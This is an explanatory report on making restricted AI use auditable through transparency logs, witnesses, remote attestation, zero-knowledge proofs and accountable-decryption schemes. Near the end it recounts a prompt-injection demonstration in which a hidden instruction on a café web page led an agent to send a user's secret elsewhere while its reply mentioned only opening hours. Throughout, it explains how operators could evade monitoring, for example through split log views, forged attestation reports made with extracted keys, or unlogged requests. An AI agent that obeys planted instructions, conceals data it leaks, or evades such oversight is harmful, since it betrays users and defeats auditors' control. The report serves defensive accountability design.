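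When a log shows different views to different clients, only someone with tree heads from both views can easily detect it. The engineers who designed the browsers' logs became more cautious about this problem over time. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) said that comparing tree heads removes the need to trust logs blindly. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) concedes that a log can defeat the protocol's auditing by showing clients different views. Because the new version leaves the comparison of tree heads to other mechanisms, it advises treating each log as a trusted third party.

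Kao proves that nobody can feasibly find two different histories that end in the same chain value, a property called non-equivocation. Despite its name, this property does not rule out split views, because an operator can give the firm one chain value and the auditor another.

The most direct remedy is for readers to compare tree heads, which engineers call gossip. In Crosby and Wallach's design, clients pass each new tree head to auditors as soon as they receive it, and at least one auditor must be honest. If a client forwards a tree head and the auditor has a different root for the same number of entries, the two signatures together prove that the operator lied, and anyone can check them. But readers have to know about one another and keep comparing tree heads. Hicks (2023) reports in *SoK*, a survey of transparency logs, that readers in the browsers' system mostly don't. The operator could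 instead publish every tree head where all readers look, such as in a newspaper or on a blockchain, although Hicks notes that blockchains can be expensive and slow.

### Witnesses

A witness is an independent party that countersigns a tree head after checking that it extends the last one it signed. The open specification *tlog witness* sets out the procedure. The log keeper sends the witness its new tree head and a consistency proof linking it to the last one the witness signed. The witness checks that it knows the log, that the log keeper's signature is valid, that the proof's starting point matches its records and that the proof is correct. It then saves the new tree head and countersigns it. If the proof fails, the witness must refuse to sign and may keep the request as possible evidence of misconduct.

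Witnesses never see the entries. A tree head contains the log's name, the number of entries and the root hash. The sample in *tlog cosignature*, a related specification, describes a log of 20,852,163 entries in three short lines. An operator can therefore use a witness in another country without sending it any customer names. For the same reason, a countersignature is not evidence that the entries are true or that anyone authorised the requests. The witness does learn the number of entries, so it can work out how many requests the operator logged between two tree heads. That might be acceptable to a company but not to a military user.

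Readers need to require countersignatures from several witnesses, because an operator can show one tree to one witness and a conflicting tree to another. Suppose there are five witnesses and readers accept a tree head that three of them have signed. Two conflicting trees need six signatures, so at least one witness must sign both, and a single corrupt witness is enough for a split view. If readers require four signatures, the two trees need eight, and at least three witnesses would have to cheat. However, the log then stops whenever two witnesses are offline. All readers must also use the same list of witnesses. If the firm and the auditor trust entirely different groups, the operator can give each group its own tree.

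A subtler attack relies on delay. Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021), a design note from an open-source logging project, describes an attacker who keeps an auditor on an old tree head. The attacker then adds a bad entry, obtains valid countersignatures from witnesses and uses the entry, while the auditor believes the log hasn't changed since last week. There is only one tree, so neither the log nor any witness has provably broken a rule. The remedy is to add timestamps to tree heads. Witnesses roughly check the timestamps, and auditors accept only recent tree heads. Sigsum later added timestamps to its countersignatures.

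Few organisations run witnesses so far. transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* describes ArmoredWitness as the first sustainable network that can serve many logs regardless of their content. But one team, TrustFabric at Google, is responsible for the whole network, and the post calls for more independent operators. Google was also preparing a separate production witness, according to transparency.dev. Geomys, which is outside Google, offers another witness, but *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes it as a test system with "decent odds of encountering bugs". Five witnesses run by one company would give little protection against that company or its government, so an AI operator would need to find or recruit witnesses that do not answer to the same people.

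### Certificate Transparency

The largest test of these ideas is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record the certificates used by secure websites. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular site, and browsers rely on it when they connect. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates, and historically any of them could issue one for any site without the site's owner finding out. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates in its name. That attack prompted Google engineers to design the logs.

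In the 2013 design by Laurie and colleagues, a certificate authority sends each new certificate to a log. The log immediately returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate to its Merkle tree within a fixed time. The website presents the timestamp with the certificate, and browsers must reject a certificate that lacks one. Programs called monitors download new entries and look for particular names. If a bank's monitor finds a certificate the bank never requested, the bank can have it revoked. The log accepts only certificates it can trace to a known authority, which keeps out junk and identifies who is responsible for each entry.

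A promise to log something is weaker than proof that it is in the log. Anyone with a signed promise can later request an inclusion proof, and a log's failure to provide one is evidence of misconduct. But most browsers don't request the proof, because doing so would reveal which site the user is visiting, as Hicks explains. They instead require promises from more than one log, so that a dishonest certificate authority has to corrupt several. In newer transparency logs, software checks the inclusion proof rather than relying on a promise, and protections against split views are stronger, according to the engineer Filippo Valsorda. An AI operator starting today could require inclusion proofs from the beginning.

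Browsers phased in the logging requirement. Chrome required logging for one class of certificates in 2015 and for all newly issued ones from April 2018. In the talk *The Architecture of Accountability*, Blauzvern, a Google engineer who works on open-source transparency tools, says all major browsers now require it.

### What the logs exposed, and how they failed

The most consequential misissuance found through the logs was by Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities. On 14 September 2015, Symantec issued a certificate for google.com that Google had not requested, and Google found it in the logs within days. Symantec said it had been running tests, and its first report listed 23 test certificates. Google found more after searching the logs for a few minutes. Symantec then looked again and reported another 164 certificates covering 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody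 had registered. In response, Google required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016 onward.

In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer found more improper Symantec certificates in the logs. Google first investigated 127 certificates, then widened its inquiry to at least 30,000, issued over several years, because it no longer trusted the checks behind them. Symantec sold its certificate business later that year, and by October 2018 Chrome had stopped trusting certificates from Symantec's old system.

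The logs supplied the first evidence in both rounds and contradicted Symantec's first count. They did not reveal the full extent of the problem, because a log entry does not show how carefully an authority checked an applicant. Google learned about Symantec's checks by questioning the company, which had to answer because Google could make its certificates worthless by having Chrome reject them.

Logs have failed too. In November 2016 Aviator, a Google log, took more than the permitted 24 hours to add some certificates, and Google froze it. In May 2020 attackers used a flaw in server-management software to reach a machine with the signing key of a DigiCert log, and DigiCert closed that log to new entries. In June 2021 a single flipped bit corrupted an entry in another DigiCert log, Yeti2022. The log had already signed a tree head that did not match its contents. Nobody could repair the mismatch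 without breaking the tree's consistency, so the log had to close.

None of the three was an attempt to hide a certificate, but they show that ordinary accidents can end a log and that strict proofs cannot distinguish a hardware fault from fraud. An AI operator with only one log would have to stop serving requests or serve them unlogged whenever that log failed. Some closures are planned, however. Valsorda (2026), in *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*, reports the retirement of a log that Google had measured at 100 per cent uptime and whose archive anyone can download.

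Certificate Transparency succeeded because of two incentives outside the cryptography. Certificate authorities log their certificates because browsers reject unlogged ones, and domain owners read the logs because a false certificate lets someone impersonate them. Hicks adds that Google designed the system, runs some of the logs and makes the dominant browser, which gives it a reason and the power to keep the system working. Hicks thinks this example "does not generalise well", because the designers of most transparency systems lack that influence.

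### Who would play each role for AI use

Blauzvern recommends testing any proposed log before building it by identifying who would fill four roles: a claimant makes a claim, a believer relies on it, a verifier checks whether it is true, and an arbiter acts if it is false. In one example, a man logs his lunches for his nutritionist. He is the claimant and the nutritionist is the believer, but Blauzvern puts question marks for the verifier and the arbiter because nobody else sees what he eats. The talk lists records of AI agents' actions as future work, and Blauzvern advises their designers to do the same exercise.

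| Role | Website certificates | Restricted AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Certificate authority | Operator, which claims that each request was within its authorisation |
| Believer | Browser | Authoriser, regulator and public |
| Verifier | Domain owner | The firm for its own entries, and an auditor |
| Arbiter | Browser maker | Regulator or court |

Of the roles in a transparency log, the believer carries over least well to AI use. A browser that rejects an unlogged certificate protects its own user, who would otherwise be the victim. The person who receives an exploit from an AI model may be the wrongdoer, who has no reason to reject an unlogged exploit because it works just as well as a logged one. Someone therefore has to block unlogged responses before they leave the operator's system.

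Verifiers also have a harder job than they do with certificates. A bank can find a false certificate because it contains the bank's name, but the 02:10 entry contains only hashes of the request and response, and an analyst who planned to attack a second bank would be unlikely to register its name. The firm can still check its own entries for requests it doesn't recognise. The IETF's design for messaging keys would help, since it lets users search for their own entries efficiently. A related system, CONIKS, disguises the names in the log so that searching for one user does not expose the others. But a firm that misused the model has no reason to report itself, so only an auditor who can read requests would find the misuse.

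Publishing all the entries would attract more verifiers, but it can also expose sensitive information. Hicks cites studies in which researchers used Certificate Transparency logs to find email addresses, business relationships, unreleased products and websites that were likely to be vulnerable. A public log of security tests would be even more useful to attackers.

An arbiter needs to know whom to blame. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols*, by Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes, defines a system as accountable if it can always identify the parties whose misconduct caused a violation. In one example, a hospital lets doctors open the files of other doctors' patients in an emergency, but only in response to a signed request, which a trusted monitor logs. The log then identifies every doctor who made such a request.

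The same approach would suit the running example. If the analyst signs each request and the authoriser signs A-117, an entry for the wrong bank implicates the analyst, or whoever had the analyst's key, if it carries the analyst's signature, and the operator if it doesn't. However, the hospital's monitor is assumed to be trustworthy, whereas the AI operator is one of the suspects. Künnemann and colleagues also accept that no system can detect every dishonest party, because two of them can pass a secret between themselves unseen. An analyst could do this by selling the exploit privately.

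### False entries and unread logs

A Merkle tree preserves a false entry as securely as a true one, and it has no record of a request that nobody entered. Hicks gives the example of a company that logs its employees' salaries so that others can look for pay gaps. The result can be false even if every calculation is correct, because the company supplied the figures. Employees could expose false figures if each could check that their own salary was in the data. The firm's own copy of the 02:10 request allows the same kind of check.

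Logs also work only if somebody checks them. Crosby and Wallach argue that an unaudited log is not tamper-evident, since an operator that knows nobody will check a tree head can tamper freely. They accept random checks, which work well against repeated tampering. Suppose an auditor checks one tree head in a hundred, chosen at random. An operator that tampers with 300 of them has about a 5 per cent chance of escaping detection, but one that tampers once has a 99 per cent chance. A single misuse of a cyber model could do serious damage, so auditors should check every tree head, which takes little work, and use random sampling only for the requests themselves.

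Even a log that people read may not lead to accountability. Hicks cites research on English local councils, where the government replaced formal audits with a duty to publish data. This weakened accountability because the public had neither the time nor the context to do the auditors' work. The same research found that in countries where official audits are corrupt, publishing data can help people get around them. A transparency log for AI use could likewise be used to replace auditors or to get around corrupt ones. It would help an auditor who already has access and a budget, but it would not be a good reason to do without an auditor.

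Hicks sees a weakness in giving evidence only to regulators, because they are not the people a bad system harms and companies can treat their fines as a cost of business. Hicks therefore prefers transparency that ordinary users can act on. That is difficult for restricted AI, where most log entries must stay secret, but a firm or its client could still receive proof of the entries that concern it.

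The case of Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, shows why that would be worth having. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran its branches over shortfalls the software reported, while it controlled the information about the software's errors. If the firm had its own copy of the 02:10 entry and a countersigned tree head, it would not depend on the operator's records as those people depended on the Post Office's.

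## Proving which software and model answered a request

A transparency log preserves whatever the operator's software writes, including false entries. To trust the 02:10 entry, an outsider needs to know which program wrote it and which model produced the response. Remote attestation addresses this by having a chip in the server sign a statement of which software is running. That software usually runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the hardware isolates so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or change what runs inside.

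### How remote attestation works

Suppose the operator publishes the code of the program that checks A-117, runs the model and writes the log. An auditor has read the code and wants to know whether the server really runs it. The check has four steps:

1. As the server starts, each piece of software hashes the next piece before handing over to it. The chip combines these hashes into a running value, M, using the rule M_new = H(M_old ‖ H(next piece)). This is a hash chain like the one for log entries, and its final value is called the measurement. If the operator changes one line of the program, the measurement changes.
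2. The auditor sends the server a fresh random number. The chip puts this number and the measurement in a report and signs it with a private key that should never leave the hardware. The random number stops the operator from reusing a report it made before changing the software.
3. The auditor checks the chip's certificate, in which the manufacturer, such as Intel, confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
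4. The auditor compares the measurement with a published value. Ideally the auditor also compiles the published code and calculates the value independently, which requires a build process that gives an identical result every time.

The attestation report covers what the server loaded, but not everything that happened afterwards. A hacker can exploit a flaw in the running program without changing the measurement. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists vulnerable code inside the TEE and applications that log customers' requests among the risks its system doesn't cover. Attestation therefore helps only if somebody competent has read the code.

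It also takes another step to connect the report to a particular response. The program can create a signing key inside the TEE, include the public half in the signed report and use the private half to sign each response. OpenGradient's *private inference*, the documentation for a commercial service, describes a signature over

H(H(request) ‖ H(response) ‖ time)

If the 02:10 entry included such a signature, the auditor could confirm that the approved program had handled that request and response. But OpenGradient also offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which presumably run on other companies' servers. For those models, the signature would then show what passed through OpenGradient's TEE, but not which model produced the response.

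### Graphics processors and model weights

Large AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from a server's main processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes two ways to protect GPUs. Some, including NVIDIA's H100, have their own TEE and can sign their own measurements. A GPU without these features can instead be an extension of the main processor's TEE.

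If the GPU has its own TEE, the auditor has to check both the GPU and the main processor. Cohere, an AI company that sells such a service, uses an NVIDIA service to compare the GPU's measurements with NVIDIA's reference values and an Intel service to verify the main processor. The auditor then relies on both manufacturers to protect their keys and publish the right values.

The protection can add little delay. Hazy Research, a Stanford group, tested a prototype on an H100 in *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025). With a 32-billion-parameter model and inputs of about 8,000 tokens (word fragments), the TEE added less than 1 per cent to the response time. This result may not apply to the largest models, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more and run on many GPUs. The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic also does not cover the security of the connections between GPUs.

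The server can hash a model's weights like any other file, and the serving program can add this hash to the measurement when it loads them. Alternatively, the program can contain the expected hash and load only weights that match it, so the program's measurement also covers the weights. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) demonstrated a related technique using a security chip found in most servers. The system measured the software at start-up and then tied the training data and procedure to the resulting weights. It worked only for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and no third party had audited it.

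The operator can publish a hash of its weights without revealing them, but somebody has to connect the hash to a known model. If METR recorded the hash while testing the cyber model, the auditor could confirm that the server loaded the tested weights. Without such a record, the auditor would learn only that the server had the same weights as the day before.

Even a familiar hash is not enough to identify the system that answered. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, points out that hidden instructions, extra documents or changes to how the system chooses words can alter a model's behaviour without touching its weights. Suppose the model gives each possible next word w a probability P(w). The operator can add a number s(w) to the model's score for each word, which makes the new probability proportional to

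P(w) · e^s(w)

To make the probabilities Q(w) instead, the operator sets s(w) = log(Q(w)/P(w)), and the formula gives exactly Q(w). This works for any Q that uses only words the original model could have produced. Someone who sees only the responses therefore cannot tell whether the weights or the added layer produced them.

This matters especially for restricted models. If Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, which differ in their safeguards, share the same weights, a hash of the weights cannot distinguish them. The measurement would also have to cover the hidden instructions, the filters and the rules for choosing words.

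Attestation can also control access to the weights. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a system in which the model's owner encrypts the weights and a server can decrypt them only after passing attestation. An administrator who copied the encrypted file to another machine couldn't run it. But the owner normally also has an unencrypted copy, so a senior executive could order staff to run that copy on an ordinary server. For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that owners may want to isolate the weights from the start of training, so that even the owner has no direct access.

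### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The main deployed example is Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how the system combines attestation with a public transparency log. Apple adds the measurements of all the software on the servers to the log. Before sending a request, the user's device checks that a server's attested measurements match a release in the log, then encrypts the request so that only servers that pass can read it. Apple can't silently switch to an unlisted version, because users' devices would refuse to send it requests.

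Researchers can inspect more of this system than of an ordinary cloud service. Apple promises to publish every production software image, including the operating system, and provides tools for running a version on a Mac. It also publishes some of the security-critical source code and pays for reports of serious flaws. The servers have no remote shell, which administrators normally use to log in and run commands, and they accept no new code while running. These restrictions make the software a server loaded at start-up a better guide to what it does later.

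However, Apple can publish the images up to 90 days after their log entries. A harmful version could handle requests in the meantime, although its measurement would be in the log and researchers could ask why Apple had not published a matching image.

Users also have to trust Apple in several roles. On its original servers, Apple designs the chips, issues their certificates, approves the software and makes the devices that check all this. An outside observer monitors the hardware inspections, which include detailed imaging of components before Apple seals each server. This protects well against a rogue employee or a compromised supplier. But if Apple itself were the suspect, or a government could compel it to cooperate, the auditor would still be relying on certificates that Apple issued.

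In June 2026 Apple extended the system to servers in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only list of every machine involved. For components that could leak user data, attestation depends on at least two independent manufacturers. The machines use Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, by Google engineers Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), adds that Google and Apple developed open-source software for the layer beneath Apple's. Google runs the data centres and Apple controls which software its devices accept, so the power to cheat is divided between them. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer, and InfoQ (2026) reported that an updated security guide would follow later in the year.

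An AI operator could not copy Apple's design as is to enforce A-117. Private Cloud Compute hides who sent each request and deletes the content after responding, whereas an auditor of restricted AI needs a record of both. The operator could use the same attestation to show that its software keeps such a record. But it could not leave the check to the user's device, because someone misusing a cyber model would skip the check and accept an unlogged exploit. Instead, a failed check would have to keep the weights locked or block the server's outgoing traffic.

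### What other companies offer

Google launched a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips, and Google had the security firm NCC Group review it. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open design for ordinary server hardware, says Google's assurances are hard to verify because the code is closed and Google provides no software images to inspect. Outsiders therefore have to rely mainly on Google and the reviewer it chose.

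Meta announced Private Processing for WhatsApp in April 2025. The design includes a third-party log of approved software and access to the software images for researchers. In that respect it is closer to Apple's service than to Google's. It uses AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs, and because Meta makes neither, it can't issue their certificates itself.

Cohere's *Security Model* lists Cohere itself and the cloud provider among the parties a customer doesn't have to trust. It says that the build process and the software inside the TEE are open to audit. Some of the hardware makers' low-level software remains closed.

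In 2025, Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company, published a technical approach to confidential inference, which means running a model inside a TEE. Their paper sets out principles and sketches a system, but *OpenPcc* notes that it came without an implementation that anyone could deploy. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* is therefore right to credit Anthropic with publishing an approach, and Ansari is also right that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented confidential inference. Anthropic's newer Enterprise Frontier Safeguards help with privacy but are not evidence of which model answered a request.

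Ansari's finding is out of date for OpenAI because it relied on company documents from 22 May. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced Private Inference in September and began a pilot with a small group of customers on 25 November. Prompts and responses stay encrypted while isolated hardware processes them, in what OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments". An auditor of restricted AI would also need to know whether the attestation identifies the model and its safeguards, and whether anyone besides the customer can check it, because a service could protect a customer's secrets without meeting either condition.

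OpenAI had been working towards this for some time. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argued that attestation and encryption could support safety monitoring as well as privacy. The LessWrong essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* put the probability that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch private AI clouds by mid-2027 at about 70 per cent. The essay also listed as a benefit that the provider of such a service couldn't hand over users' queries in response to a subpoena. That would seriously hinder an investigation of misuse, unless the attested software had already sent a record somewhere else.

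### Physical attacks on TEEs

In 2025, academic researchers published three attacks in which someone with physical access to a server defeated its TEE using cheap equipment.

| Attack | Products affected | Cost of equipment | Manufacturers' reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | About $50 | Physical attacks are outside what the products protect against |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | Intel gave the same answer and advised using physically secure data centres |
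| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD gave the same answer, and AMD planned no fix |

The attackers also needed control of the server's operating system. A remote hacker would have trouble meeting both conditions, but an operator that owns its servers already meets them.

WireTap and TEE.fail matter most for verification because they extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. With such a key, an operator could produce a valid report for the approved program while running something else. TEE.fail also showed that an attacker could use keys stolen from the main processor to undermine the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs. NVIDIA's documentation puts physical attacks out of scope, along with side channels, which are indirect leaks such as variations in timing.

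If an auditor accepts a report from any genuine Intel chip, the operator can extract a key from one machine and use it to sign reports for many others. Manufacturers can revoke a stolen key once they learn of the theft, but an operator that attacked its own server would have no reason to tell them.

The manufacturers' position makes sense for their usual customers. A hospital that rents servers from a cloud company worries mostly about hackers and curious administrators, and it can choose a company with good locks and guards. But Intel's advice to use a secure data centre doesn't help an auditor who suspects the data centre's owner, because the owner controls the locks and guards.

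Apple's measures reduce this problem. A public list of approved machines makes it harder to substitute an unknown one, and requiring evidence from two manufacturers means one stolen key is not enough. An AI operator could also rent servers from an unrelated company in another country and let inspectors seal them. The operator would then need the hosting company's help to tamper with the hardware, and a government would have to control both. Another option is to monitor the cables that carry traffic in and out of the data centre instead of relying on the chips.

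Attestation still helps against most of the adversaries in the running example. An administrator who might otherwise be able to disable logging by editing a settings file would have to find a flaw in published software or physically tamper with a server, which usually takes more skill and perhaps accomplices who might talk. If the operator's leadership is determined to cheat, however, a valid attestation report from the operator's own building is fairly weak evidence.

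### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof can show which model produced a response without relying on trusted hardware. The operator first publishes a commitment to the weights. After answering the 02:10 request, it computes a proof that running the committed model on the committed request gives the committed response. The auditor can check the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights. The operator cannot feasibly construct a valid proof of a false result, even if it owns the server.

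Producing the proof is difficult because it takes a lot of computation to account for the enormous number of multiplications a model performs. The proof also has to cover steps that are awkward to express in the whole-number arithmetic these proofs use, so developers often produce it for a slightly rounded version of the model. If the model picks its words partly at random, the operator must commit to the random numbers in advance. Otherwise, the operator could try different numbers until it got a response it liked.

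zkGPT, published in 2025, could prove a run of GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version has a little over 100 million parameters, in under 25 seconds. In 2024, researchers at the University of Waterloo reported that their zkLLM could prove a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. If the time grew in proportion to model size, a trillion-parameter model would take about 19 hours on the same equipment, assuming it had enough memory. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each word, which could reduce the time considerably.

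MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* puts the slowdown at several orders of magnitude. Ansari's readiness scale places attested inference two to three years from reaching AI companies' products and zero-knowledge proofs five to ten years away. These time ranges are rough categories, not forecasts for particular systems.

For auditing, the time a proof takes matters less than the computation it requires. The security firm needs its answer at 02:10, but the auditor could wait until the next day for the proof, as long as the operator had already committed to the request and response. The operator could also prove only a sample of its responses, which the auditor would choose after the operator had committed to them all. If the auditor picked one response in a thousand, the average computation for proofs per response would fall by a factor of a thousand. Like random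 checks of tree heads, sampling would probably expose an operator that regularly substituted a different model but miss a single substitution. The proofs also wouldn't cover an unlogged request like the one at 02:40.

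## Making a log entry a condition of use

Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs provide evidence about requests that took the proper route, but an operator can hide a request by sending it another way. Accountable-access cryptography tries to prevent this by keeping a key or service unusable until evidence of its use is on record. Researchers developed it mainly for police access to encrypted messages, where an agency with a key could otherwise read anything in secret. In *Abuse-Resistant Government Backdoors*, Kaptchuk wants the master key to be mathematically unusable unless the warrant follows the rules and an audit trail exists.

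### Ryan's device and its log

As a teenager, the computer scientist Mark Ryan didn't want to tell his parents where he went in the evenings. They agreed that he would leave the details in a sealed envelope, which they could open if he didn't come home. If he came back on time, he could see that the envelope was intact.

A computer file offers no such sign, because anyone with the key can decrypt a copy without leaving a trace. Ryan (2017), in *Making Decryption Accountable*, therefore puts the key in a hardware device that controls its use. The key never leaves the device, which also stores the root hash of a Merkle-tree log as it last saw it. To decrypt something, the key's user has to:

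1. ask the device for the root hash it last saw
2. add the decryption request to the log
3. get the log's new root hash
4. get an inclusion proof that the request is in the log
5. get a consistency proof that the new log extends the one the device last saw

The user then gives the device the request, the new root and both proofs. If the proofs are valid, the device decrypts the data and replaces the old root with the new one.

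The inclusion proof prevents the user from skipping the log entry. The consistency proof prevents the user from showing the device a throwaway log that contains the request and then going back to a log without it. Once the device has stored the new root, it will accept only logs that contain the request.

A split view is still possible, and comparing tree heads is harder here than with browsers because the device can't reliably take part. In Ryan's design, the device can also sign its stored root together with a fresh value that nobody could have predicted, such as the date and that day's closing value of a stock exchange. The fresh value shows the signature is recent, and people can check that the signed root matches their own view of the log. If they can't get a signature or read the log, Ryan says, they should assume the arrangement has failed.

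How much the log entry reveals depends on its purpose. A hash of the encrypted file lets the file's owner see that someone decrypted it. With a value that nobody can link to a particular file, people can only count decryptions.

The device guarantees only that people can detect decryptions. Separate rules have to specify who may request decryptions and for what purposes. The device also needs a trustworthy maker, and Ryan suggests an international coalition of companies with reputations to protect.

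### Splitting a key among several holders

Anyone who breaks into Ryan's device gets the whole key. A threshold scheme reduces this risk by splitting the key into n shares and requiring at least k of them to use it.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Suppose the secret is the number 42 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The person setting up the scheme picks two random numbers, here 11 and 7, and writes

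f(x) = 42 + 11x + 7x²

Holder 1 gets f(1), holder 2 gets f(2), and so on. The arithmetic is modulo 97, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 97. The five shares are then 60, 92, 41, 4 and 78. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can work out where it starts. Holders 1, 2 and 3 compute

3 × 60 − 3 × 92 + 41 = −55

and −55 equals 42 modulo 97. Two holders learn nothing about the secret, because for each of the 97 possible secrets there is exactly one curve through their two points. Real schemes use numbers with dozens of digits.

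This method is flawed for accountability because whoever combines the shares has the key and can use it again without asking. Threshold decryption avoids this problem. Each holder uses its share to compute a partial result for one encrypted message, and three partial results together open that message without anyone assembling the full key. The holders can also generate their shares jointly, so that nobody knows the key at the start.

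In *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)*, Cheval, Moreira and Ryan (2023) combine threshold decryption with Ryan's log. Each holder runs a simple program that stores the latest root hash and two keys, checks the same two proofs as Ryan's device, and computes its partial result only if both proofs are valid. Charities and foundations could run these programs. The researchers used an automated tool to prove that if somebody else learns an honest user's encrypted secret, the user will find the decryption request in the log, provided the user can read and verify the log. The proof assumes that the holders follow the rules, so it doesn't cover collusion among them.

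Li, Li and colleagues, in *Accountable Decryption made Formal and Practical*, put the key service in a TEE but plan for the hardware to fail. The TEE has only part of each key, so an attacker who breaks into it still can't read the data. Inspectors also pose as ordinary users and check that their requests appear in the log. If the TEE regularly leaves requests out of the log, the inspectors will probably notice, but they could miss a single omission. With 300,000 entries in the log, decryption took about 5.5 milliseconds.

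### Access to future and past messages

In *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (2021), Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer asked how far cryptography could replace trust in devices and key holders. The parties in their system are users who send encrypted messages, law enforcement, and a judge. The system also includes a public ledger.

Before using a warrant that a judge has signed, law enforcement must activate it by publishing two things on the ledger. One is a proof that the warrant complies with a policy agreed in advance, such as a limit on the number of targets. The other is some agreed information about the warrant, which could leave out the target's name.

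For future messages, the sender's software encrypts each message twice, once for the recipient and once for law enforcement. The second copy opens only if an active warrant covers the message and otherwise reveals nothing about it. Law enforcement posts an encrypted warrant to the ledger, and the sender's software combines it with the message without revealing what the warrant covers. The warrant must therefore be posted before the message is sent, and the sender's software must check the ledger regularly. The general scheme is very inefficient, but a simpler one works if warrants name particular users.

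Access to past messages is much harder, because the sender encrypted them before anyone knew which warrants would exist. The traditional answer is a master key, which a thief could use without leaving a trace. Green and colleagues instead use extractable witness encryption, which locks a message with a statement rather than a key. The statement is roughly "a judge approved a warrant covering this message, and the required information is on the ledger", and anyone with proof of it can open the message. But such encryption probably can't exist for every type of statement. Green and colleagues also prove that any system meeting their definition for past messages would imply a form of extractable witness encryption, so another design wouldn't avoid the difficulty. They stress that they aren't proposing either system for real use.

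Police may not always need the harder version. *Accountable Metadata-Hiding Escrow* argues that suspects will probably use a service again after coming under suspicion, so investigators can wait for new messages.

The weights of a restricted AI model resemble past messages in that the operator encrypts them once, before anyone knows which requests will be legitimate, and the key opens them for every purpose. This makes access harder to restrict, even though an authoriser can approve each request before anyone sends it. An insider who decrypts the weights can also keep them permanently. A practical system therefore has to rely on key holders or hardware, and it should never hand over the weights. Kaptchuk (2020) describes how to make a program's execution in a TEE conditional on the contents of a public ledger. The weights could then stay inside the TEE, which would answer a request only after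 verifying proof that the request was in the log.

### Sealed warrants and forged ones

A court can also hold an investigator accountable without announcing what the investigator is looking for. In 2014 the White House planned to leave Americans' phone records with the phone companies and require the National Security Agency to get a warrant to access them. Joshua Kroll, Edward Felten, Dan Boneh and a colleague responded with a protocol that divides trust among a court, an investigator and the organisation that has the data.

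Felten's summary for CITP, *Secure protocols for accountable warrant execution*, describes a protocol in which the court publishes a sealed version of each order. The investigator can't read a record without a valid order for it and a published sealed version of that order. If somebody later challenges the order, the court can unseal it and show which record it covered. The phone company doesn't necessarily learn at the time which record the investigator read. In the team's tests, the protocol was reasonably fast even with national-scale data.

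In the running example, the authoriser corresponds to the court, the security firm to the investigator and the operator to the phone company. A published commitment to A-117 would serve as the sealed order. The free-software campaigner Richard Stallman objected in a comment on Felten's post that such systems make agencies obey the courts but don't protect a whistleblower whom the state has labelled a criminal. Similarly, a government that controls the authoriser could approve whatever it liked, although it would have to leave a record.

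Orders also have to be genuine. *WarrInt* (Ukani, Greer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2023 the phone company Verizon obeyed a forged search warrant and gave a woman's address to her stalker. US courts can't easily prevent such forgeries with ordinary digital signatures, because clerks add case numbers after the judge has signed, and the documents often pass through printers and scanners. AI authorisations have no such established procedures to work around, so an authoriser can issue A-117 as a signed digital record from the start.

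### CORDE

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, November 2026) presents CORDE, a system that makes a log entry a condition of sending data out of an AI service. CORDE is designed for AI agents that handle users' private data inside a TEE. These agents often have to contact the outside world, for example to search the web, and might reveal a secret when they do.

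Before any of the user's data leaves the TEE, the agent's software prepares a declaration that states the exact contents, the recipient and a reason. It sends the declaration to a ledger in a second TEE and releases the data only after the ledger confirms that the declaration is in the log.

In a demonstration, a user told an agent a secret and later asked it for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address, and the agent obeyed. Its answer gave only the opening hours, but the declaration contained the outgoing request, so the user could discover the leak.

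CORDE prevents split views by tying the agent's software to one log. The ledger generates a key pair inside its TEE, and the public key identifies the log. Before sending any data, the user checks through attestation that the agent's software will use only that log. The user later checks the declarations with the same public key, so declarations from a different log would fail this check. Each user's declarations are also numbered. The ledger signs the latest number together with a random value from the user, who can then confirm that no declarations are missing.

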